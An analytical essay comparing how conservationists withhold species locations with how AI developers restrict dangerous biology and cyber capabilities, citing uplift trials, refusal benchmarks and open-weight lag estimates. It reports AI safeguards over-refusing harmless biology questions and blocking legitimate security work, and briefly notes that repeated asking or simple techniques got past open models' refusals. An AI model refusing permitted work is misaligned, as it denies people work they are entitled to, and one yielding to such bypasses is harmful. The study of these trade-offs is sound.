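Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this sort in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

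The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus that carries a fluorescent marker. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to work out the method themselves and pick materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This gap could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were less useful for assembling DNA because they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

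The trial doesn't rule out that the models made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Rare outcomes make effects hard to detect, as in the study of traded reptiles proposed earlier. By the same formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

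Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, so the models seem to have helped modestly.

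The models' age might explain the weak result. Participants mainly had access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Developers have since replaced all of these with much stronger models. Safeguards can't explain the result, because the developers' safety classifiers were off.

The participants were also beginners, with four hours of training in how to use a language model. An experienced biologist is more likely to notice a wrong DNA sequence and ask a better question, so the trial can't measure how much a model helps trained people. But it also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which a real wrongdoer would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

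The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the Forum had no authority over the design. The team also registered its main outcome in advance, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from, so the funding is little reason to doubt the result.

### Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk

For newer models, most of the public evidence on biological risk comes from the developers. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds, which it defines in the document it published with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The trial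 in Boston is relevant only to CB-1, and only indirectly, because its participants had even less background than that threshold assumes.

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the same verdict. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit how far it can replace scarce experts. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed outside commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

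One reason for doubt is that testing is slow compared with the release of new models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the verdict on Mythos 5.1 and points out how much it depends on tests that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Tests with people are probably more realistic, as the gap between benchmark scores and the Boston results suggests, but they take longer. Anthropic released three generations of strong models in the ten weeks from 1 September, while the Boston trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory alone and came out six months later.

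The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' policies, records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. CB-2 now requires a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test seems harder to meet, so a model just below the new threshold might have been above the old one.

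Anthropic's most alarming claim is that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", including capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The claim is based on the company's own tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If so, either the uplift has grown a great deal since the Boston trial or it goes mainly to people with more skill. Outsiders would need details of the tests to judge the claim, and some of those details may be hazardous. Anthropic acted on the claim by blocking questions from paying customers, so it isn't purely promotional.

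### How much better is Mythos at hacking?

Outsiders can check more of the claims about cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic first gave to about fifty organisations. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits for known flaws. On the combined score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

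Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement at simulated attacks that take many steps. The released version fully took over one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

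The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily checked open-source software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

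This evidence fits Anthropic's decision to keep withholding exploit writing in Fable 5.1, because that ability showed the clearest improvement.

None of these tests measures what a criminal achieves with the model. They are like checking how precise a coordinate is without finding out whether a thief needs it. A trial like the one in Boston could have security students attack a practice network with and without a model, and compare how far they get.

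### Misuse that has already happened

There are real cases of people trying to do harm with AI, but they are weaker evidence that AI made those people more capable. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treated cyberattacks using AI as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, such as state-level actors using AI to carry out attacks semi-autonomously.

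In biology, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". The account comes from Anthropic itself. Like the printouts in the South African guesthouse, it is evidence that people who might misuse the information had it, but not that they needed it. A check on professional standing might well have let these users through because they were scientists.

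AI developers do have one advantage over the police in such cases. The police have no record of a poacher reading a map, but a company that hosts its model can often see what a suspect asked and what the model answered. An expert could then judge how much those answers added to what a textbook contains.

### How often do safeguards refuse harmless biology questions?

The best independent figures come from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 questions. A model should answer 144 of them for anyone. It should refuse to answer the other 398 for the general public, but should answer 149 of those 398 for verified researchers. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

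Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. They were also among the best at refusing the hazardous questions. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, while Mistral's models refused only about 10%.

The team deliberately included harmless questions about risky subjects, such as virology and biosafety, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly refused questions on those subjects. A student who uses Sonnet 4.6 therefore shouldn't expect it to refuse a quarter of all biology questions. Safeguards can also improve without blocking this many harmless questions. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of hazardous questions to refusing 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, and the model still answered nearly all the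 harmless ones.

Later results are more extreme. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions on 29 October, refusing about 90. A week later it answered 56.7%. It refused about 99% of the hazardous questions on both dates, so Anthropic had removed many needless refusals without any visible loss of protection. SecureBio traced the change to the filter around the model.

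Anthropic wrote in its document on Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". Both findings can be right, because Anthropic was describing its standard tests of general conduct, while SecureBio asked about biology that borders on dangerous topics, where an additional filter operates. Still, a biologist who relied on Anthropic's summary would not have expected the refusals that SecureBio found.

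The benchmark misses some of what professionals lose when a model refuses. It counts a refusal as correct for all 398 hazardous questions, including the 149 that a verified virologist should be able to ask. Opus 5.5 answers almost none of those 149 for a virologist who hasn't been through verification. However, some blocked users get an answer from a weaker model, so they lose less than people who get nothing.

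### Figures that only the company can check

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is an average over all users, many of whom never ask about biology, so a biologist could have been interrupted in nearly every session without raising the average much.

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks that followed in August is a relative figure from the company's own testing, and it doesn't give the share of harmless questions that Fable 5 still passes to a weaker model. The 60% improvement in cybersecurity has the same limitation.

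The evidence that restrictions hinder medical work is mostly anecdotal. Constantin describes users whose harmless requests triggered the safeguards and whose sessions stopped halfway through a task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and after the August update one person remarked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Some medical research also involves subjects that remain restricted. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom, and anyone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen.

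Nobody seems to have published a survey of what blocked researchers did next. They might have switched to another company's model, applied for special access, or dropped the question. These outcomes differ greatly in how much they hinder research, but a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### The same model with and without its safeguards

Safeguards also hinder some work that has nothing to do with the danger. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, points to a footnote in Anthropic's own results. According to the footnote, Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that didn't involve security.

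This is the closest AI counterpart to the Korean experiment with obscured frog records, but it is a single test and doesn't measure how much real work people lose. Anthropic reported the result itself, though it had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

Users can misunderstand the cause of such losses, just as some modellers misunderstand random points on a map. When Fable 5 returned in July after the government's ban, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less capable. According to paddo, an outside testing firm found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Passing tasks to a fallback model may also reduce safety. In Anthropic's own attack tests on the next version, every successful attack worked against the fallback model.

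There is less evidence about blocked security professionals. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work. The September document on Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" while the company works on false positives. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much legitimate work is blocked.

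### Who is left out?

Researchers know more about the rules for restricted programmes than about the people those rules exclude. Axios argued in June that access to the best models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. If so, a capable firm outside a programme loses business as well as access to the models, and its clients may get worse protection.

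The US government's June ban on foreign nationals is the clearest example of excluding applicants for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic cut off everyone to comply, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. When the government first relented two weeks later, it allowed Mythos 5 only for just over 100 American companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that it was unclear which ones. In early July, it was still uncertain when and how allied countries would get the company's models, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

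A hospital in Portugal may run the same vulnerable software as a hospital in Ohio, so excluding foreign defenders causes harm that nationality rules don't take into account. None of these reports measures that harm, for instance by counting attacks that an excluded organisation could have prevented.

In biology, access restrictions probably affect independent scientists most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for the less restricted model, but doesn't mention independent scientists. These scientists may have as much trouble getting access as amateur botanists who want exact orchid records.

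An AI company with more qualified applicants for access than places could use a lottery to measure how exclusion affects security work. If the security teams that won places fixed more serious flaws than the equally qualified teams that lost, the difference would show how many fixes were lost by excluding teams. The lottery would add no risk, because the company would admit the same number of teams without it.

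### How the evidence compares with ecology's

The evidence on harm comes from better-designed research for AI than for species locations. The Boston trial assigned people at random and measured what they could do, whereas the evidence that published coordinates help poachers consists of seizures, timing and a few well-known anecdotes. But poachers have certainly stripped hillsides, while the trial measured only a harmless substitute for making a weapon. Most other evidence about AI concerns what models can do in tests.

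Ecologists have measured the harm done by restricting information better than AI researchers have. The Korean and Argentine teams measured how far obscuring location records distorts a map, while AI researchers have refusal rates and a 5.1-point gap on one test. Neither field has traced these effects to their practical consequences, such as a reserve placed in the wrong valley or a vaccine that arrives late.

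The AI evidence also goes out of date much faster. The Korean result should hold as long as iNaturalist obscures locations in the same way, while SecureBio's figure for Opus 5.5 changed by almost 20 points in a week. A one-off study of refusals may therefore describe safeguards that the developer has already changed.

Developers could fill part of this gap more easily than ecologists can fill theirs. A company that keeps records of blocked requests could remove the users' identities, give a random sample to outside biologists and security experts every month, and publish the share that these reviewers consider harmless.

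## When is secrecy worth its cost if the information may come out anyway?

When a museum or an AI company withholds information, it hinders research and frustrates users immediately, but the protection lasts only until somebody leaks or rediscovers the information. If that is likely to happen soon, secrecy may not be worth the harm it does. Ecologists have a formula for weighing this harm against the protection, but it leaves out time, which matters a great deal when a competitor is only a few months behind.

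### Scoring each option

Managers who discover a rare species, or a new population of one, have several options between publishing everything and staying silent. The decision tree by Tulloch and colleagues helps them choose, but it doesn't weigh the chance that a hidden location comes out anyway. Ryan, Nicholson and colleagues, in *The costs and benefits of publicising species discoveries*, include that chance by giving every option a score:

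score = B − C − p(Cₚ − C)

B is the option's benefit to the species' conservation, such as donations. C is its cost if nothing leaks, such as wardens' wages or damage by visitors. The chance that everything becomes public anyway is p, and Cₚ is the cost if everything is public. Managers have to express B, C and Cₚ in the same unit, such as money. The last part of the formula is the extra cost of a leak multiplied by p. If the managers publish everything, C already equals Cₚ, so this part is zero.

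Suppose a conservation group finds a tortoise that everyone thought was extinct, living in a single valley. The group estimates the following, in thousands of dollars:

| Option | B | C | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: announce the tortoise and the valley | 100 | 150 | 1 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Partial: announce only the tortoise | 70 | 20 | 0.2 | 70 − 20 − 0.2 × 130 = 24 |
| Secret: tell only the wildlife agency | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 − 5 − 0.1 × 145 = −9.5 |

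Partial disclosure scores highest because it brings in most of the donations and avoids most of the poaching. But an announcement also prompts people to look for the valley. If the group has underestimated their chance of finding it, and the true figure is above about 0.46, partial disclosure scores lower than secrecy. Above about 0.77, it also scores lower than publishing everything.

If every option is sure to leak, the group loses 150 whichever it chooses. The scores become −50 for public, −80 for partial and −140 for secret, so publishing is best because it brings in the most money.

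The formula behind that conclusion assumes that a leak brings all the harm of publicity but none of its benefits. This is realistic if only poachers learn about the valley. If the leak reaches the newspapers, though, donors may give as much as they would have after an announcement. In the extreme case where they give exactly as much and a leak is certain, all three options score −50, so the group's choice no longer matters.

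The formula doesn't require managers to know how likely the species is to go extinct. Ryan and colleagues assume only that this likelihood falls as the resources for conserving the species grow. The starting risk and the shape of the relationship are the same for every option, so the option with the highest score also has the lowest extinction risk.

This reasoning uses average outcomes, which can make it easy to overlook the risk of a disaster. The score is the same for a 10% chance of losing 145 tortoises as for a certain loss of 14.5. If the valley holds the only tortoises left, losing 145 could end the species, while losing 14.5 probably couldn't. Ryan and colleagues recognise that the best choice may depend on a manager's attitude to risk. A cautious manager could consider each option's worst plausible outcome as well as its score.

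### When partial disclosure is the worst choice

Ryan and colleagues tested the formula on four invented species, and partial disclosure did not always score well. For a species that attracts tourists, they assumed that announcing its name and reserve would cost 4 million, almost as much as the 4.5 million for full publicity, because visitors would come either way. With local community groups involved, this partial disclosure scored −1.9 million, compared with 0.5 million for full publicity and about 2.3 million for telling only the government and those groups.

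For a species that poachers want, telling only the government scored 940,100, far above the −1.9 million for also announcing the species and its reserve and the −2 million for publishing everything.

The same example shows why it can be hard to decide whom to trust. Ryan and colleagues assumed that also telling community groups would raise the benefit from 1 million to 1.5 million, but would raise the chance of a leak from 1% to 10%. Their results table gives 691,000 for this option, which is worse than telling only the government. But the inputs they list give 991,000 (1,500,000 − 10,000 − 0.1 × 4,990,000), which is slightly better, so on those figures the help of local people outweighs the added risk of a leak.

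### What people who kept species secret expected

Ryan and colleagues also surveyed people who knew about real decisions to withhold some or all of the information about a species that was newly discovered, rediscovered or found in a new area. Eight people returned the questionnaire, each reporting on a different species, and seven of them gave numbers.

For each of the three options, the informants estimated the lowest, highest and most likely cost and benefit, and how confident they were in the range. They also estimated the chance of a leak. Ryan and colleagues turned the ranges into probability curves, drew 1,000 random sets of costs and benefits for each species, and calculated the scores. This is how often each option came out best:

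| Species | Public | Partial | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine tree frog | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Giant ibis | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Red handfish | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Smooth newt | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Tiger | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Wollemi pine | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Unnamed species | 35% | 46% | 19% |

Partial disclosure was most often the best option for five of the seven species. Secrecy was most often the best option for none of them and most often the worst for five.

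These results support partial disclosure less strongly than they appear to, for several reasons. The first is how Ryan and colleagues chose the cases. Somebody had withheld information about all eight species, and six were already partly public. Informants who had helped to choose partial disclosure had reason to judge it favourably. A survey of species whose discoverers had published everything might favour full publication.

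Some of the results also follow almost directly from the estimates. The informant for the red handfish thought that partial disclosure would have the same benefit as full publicity and the same cost as secrecy, so only a leak or the randomness of the draws could keep it from being the best option. For the unnamed species, the informant gave all three options the same range of costs, from zero to 5 billion. Partial disclosure was most often the best option for that species and also most often the worst, so the ranking is mostly noise.

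The smooth newt's result comes more from the statistics than from the informant. For publicity, the informant's most likely figures were a benefit of 50,000 and a cost of 800,000. For secrecy, they were a benefit of 800,000 and a cost of 100,000. With those figures, secrecy is the better choice even if a leak is certain. But the informant was only 20% confident that publicity's benefit would be between zero and 1 million. Because the curve can't go below zero, the other 80% of the probability falls above 1 million. Publicity's benefit therefore exceeded the informant's highest estimate in about four out of five simulations. Ryan and colleagues describe their curves as illustrative, and anyone who uses the method should check how the software handles an estimate this uncertain.

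The Wollemi pine is the most convincing case. Its informant expected partial disclosure to bring more benefit than full publicity (40 versus 25, in an unstated unit) at less than a quarter of the cost (8 versus 35). This seems plausible for a famous tree, because people can admire it and donate without knowing exactly where it grows.

The informants' written answers suggest another reason to estimate B carefully. All the informants named funding as a benefit, but they expected government agencies and charities to benefit more often than the species. They expected the drawbacks to fall mostly on the agencies and the species. An organisation that wants publicity may therefore overestimate how much it would help the animal. None of the informants claimed to have used a structured method when they made the real decision, and several found the amounts hard to estimate.

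The survey shows what informed people expected to happen. It doesn't compare their expectations with what later happened to the frogs, pines and tigers.

### Adding time to the calculation

The formula includes the chance of a leak but doesn't specify a time period, and a small chance can become large over time. If the location of the tortoises' valley has a 2% chance of becoming public each month, the chance that it leaks is about 22% within one year and 70% within five. Yet a leak in five years may do much less harm than a leak tomorrow, especially if the group has built a fence by then.

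The following rule adds time. It is an extension of Ryan and colleagues' approach that does not appear in their paper, and nobody has tested it on real decisions. Suppose that the information will become public after L months whatever its holder does. Withholding it until then is worthwhile if

L(h − b) + rH > 0

Here h is the harm and b the benefit that secrecy prevents each month. H is the harm expected after the information comes out if nobody has prepared for it, and r is the share of H that people remove by using the delay to protect the species.

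Suppose a hiking guide will describe the valley in six months. Publishing now would cause 4 units of harm a month through disturbance but bring 6 units of benefit a month through donations and research, so waiting six months loses 12 units. The group expects 100 units of harm after the guide comes out. If it can prevent 20% of that by building a fence and hiring a warden first, it saves 20 units, for a net gain of 8. Waiting breaks even if the work prevents 12% of the later harm. If the group does nothing during the six months, it loses 12 units.

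Both r and h are easy to overestimate. The group should count protective work in r only if the delay makes it possible. If publicity would have raised the money for the same fence just as quickly, the fence should be left out. Similarly, h should leave out harm that secrecy only postpones, such as a poacher taking the same thirty tortoises next year instead of this year.

The rule also helps decide when to end secrecy. In this example, each month of secrecy loses 2 units, so a longer delay makes sense only while the protection is still improving. If the fence and the warden are in place after four months, publishing then gains 12 units (20 − 8), while waiting for the guide gains only 8. The group should therefore publish as soon as the protection is in place.

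Researchers released the Night Parrot's call, for example, only once an exclusion zone protected its site. Until then, very few people had access even to recordings of the call, because birdwatchers sometimes play recordings to attract birds, which can disrupt the birds' behaviour. By 2018 the decision tree no longer led to hiding the location, because the site's protection had changed.

Without the delay, the people who used the parrot's call to find other populations might have found them up to three years earlier. Tulloch and colleagues don't estimate how much disturbance the exclusion zone prevented, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't prove that the delay did more good than harm. Still, the protective work was specific, and the people who knew the location could keep it secret until that work was done.

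### How far behind are the open models?

An AI company has less control over how long it can wait. Its model's abilities can become public without a theft, because another developer can train a model that does the same things and publish the weights. For an ability that several developers are working towards, p is close to 1, and the score alone would favour publishing. The best argument for withholding the ability is that it delays public access until one of those developers succeeds. No ecologist or AI company quoted here has applied either formula to AI, so the comparison is an inference.

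The open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a certain level and a model with public weights matching it, is a rough estimate of L. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. The estimate comes from an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, scored 165, so by this measure the best open model had not quite caught up with it. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

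The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag a few months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model of the time, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test individual skills. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer of these simulations, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

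The lag in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. When its weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made just after a release understates the typical lag. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

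A company should therefore use the lag for the specific ability it is withholding. Lags differ even between fairly similar measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture, while the overall lag was about four months in May. A company that applied the overall figure to hacking would underestimate how long it had.

Raschka's comparison covers only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that finishes a dangerous model two months before telling anyone could spend those months preparing defences, so L can be longer than the published lag for a restricted model. But the lag is also an average of past experience, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match an unusually large jump, such as the one it saw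 in April.

### Did defenders use the head start?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the meantime.

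Finding software flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. When the security firm VulnCheck counted the entries in October 2026, the ledger listed 217 flaws (about 4%) as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine covered the count in November as evidence that Glasswing had delivered few fixes.

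The 4% is a poor estimate of r, the share of later harm that the delay prevented, and could be too low. Glasswing's partners also scanned their own products and may have fixed flaws in them that never appeared in a public ledger. Maintainers may also have fixed the most dangerous flaws first, in which case 4% of the flaws could account for much more than 4% of the harm.

It could also be too high. An attacker may need only one way in, so fixing a few of a program's flaws may hardly slow the attack. A flaw that maintainers have fixed may also still threaten users who haven't received the update, because the published fix shows where the flaw is. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could work out an attack from a published fix before the update reached users.

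A delay that prevents only a small share of the harm can still be justified if the total harm is large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers with an unrestricted model would cause $10 billion of harm after it became available, and that a six-month delay would prevent 4% of that, or $400 million. This would justify a net cost of up to about $67 million a month, including lost security work and lost research. If the total harm were only $100 million, the same delay would justify less than $1 million a month. People who agree about the repair record can therefore still disagree about the delay, because they estimate the total harm differently.

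H also depends on how well the eventual open model's safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could get it to comply by asking a few more times.

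Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable. Lower prices help both attackers and poorly funded defenders, so they can increase both the harm and the benefit of release.

### The argument over a short delay

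Some commentators think the delay hardly matters. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap and that it was too late to keep these abilities from criminals. This was probably premature, because AISI's tests that summer put the best open model level with closed models from February or the previous November, all released before Mythos Preview. By late September, Uren's argument was much stronger.

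Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, objects instead that the harm avoided was small. In an earlier article, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. In terms of the rule above, he thought h and H were both low.

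A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He expects the software industry to face an expensive and difficult adjustment.

October's events are inconclusive. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, and Lambert himself sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is responding. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Criminals also need time to learn a new tool and choose targets, so a quiet month after a model's release is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

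Even a short delay is valuable mainly because it provides what AISI calls "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. A company that withholds a model's weights for a month can still publish them the next, but publishing them would end that period for good. Delay is therefore more attractive when the size of H is uncertain, as long as someone is trying to estimate it in the meantime.

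A lag can also protect people for longer than its length suggests, because each new closed model starts another one. When GLM-5.3 had reached 160 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were already at 171. Defenders who can use the newest models should therefore stay ahead of attackers who depend on open ones, for as long as the lag lasts. But this helps only if maintainers fix flaws fast enough. If a new model finds thousands of flaws every few months and maintainers fix a few hundred, the number left for the next open model to find grows each time.

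The people protecting the Night Parrot could wait for the exclusion zone, but Anthropic could not make Z.ai wait for maintainers to fix their software. For AI, how much useful work can be done in four to seven months therefore matters more than how much would be ideal. Paying maintainers to fix flaws and ship updates might raise r more than finding another thousand flaws would.

Anthropic or an independent tester could use the ledger to measure how well a head start worked. Each time a new open-weight model comes out, they could test which of the listed flaws it can find without help, then calculate what share of those had fixes that most users had installed by the model's release date. A share of 60% would mean the delay gave defenders time to fix most of the flaws the model can find, while 4% would mean most of that work remained when the head start ended.

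## Which ecological rules carry over to AI, and which do not?

AI developers could learn more from ecologists than how to use a delay well. Ecologists' guides also cover what to restrict, how to alter it and who decides. No published work seems to compare species data with AI release, so the comparisons below are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

### What AI researchers have already borrowed

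AI researchers have taken their comparisons from fields other than ecology. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call for such comparisons, pointed to biotechnology and to computer security, where researchers keep a serious flaw secret until the software's developers have had a chance to fix it. A year later, OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and its critics answered with arguments from the same field.

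Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against too readily applying computer security's disclosure rules to AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone automatically. But voice-imitation software exploits people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which programmers cannot patch. Criminals had already used such software to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

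They also compared AI with pathogens, nuclear engineering and locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because somebody would have to replace the locks by hand.

Publishing an orchid colony's location is probably more like revealing a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software. The equivalent of a patch is a fence or a warden, and somebody has to pay for one at every site. Ecology is therefore a useful comparison for AI harms that have no cheap fix, and a poorer one for hacking, where fixes exist but may arrive too slowly.

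### Restrict by harm, not by impressiveness

A species belongs on a sensitive list if publishing its location would hurt it, whether it is common or rare. By the same rule, an AI developer would restrict an ability because releasing it would enable serious harm, not because the model gets high scores.

Developers only partly follow the ecologists' rule. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and often leave out circumstances such as who is trying to do harm. iNaturalist once used the Red List in much the same way. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is closer to the ecologists' rule because it puts a model at the highest risk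 level only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree to limit how intelligent models become and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggests comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But a model's perplexity can improve because it predicts poetry better, which is no reason to restrict it.

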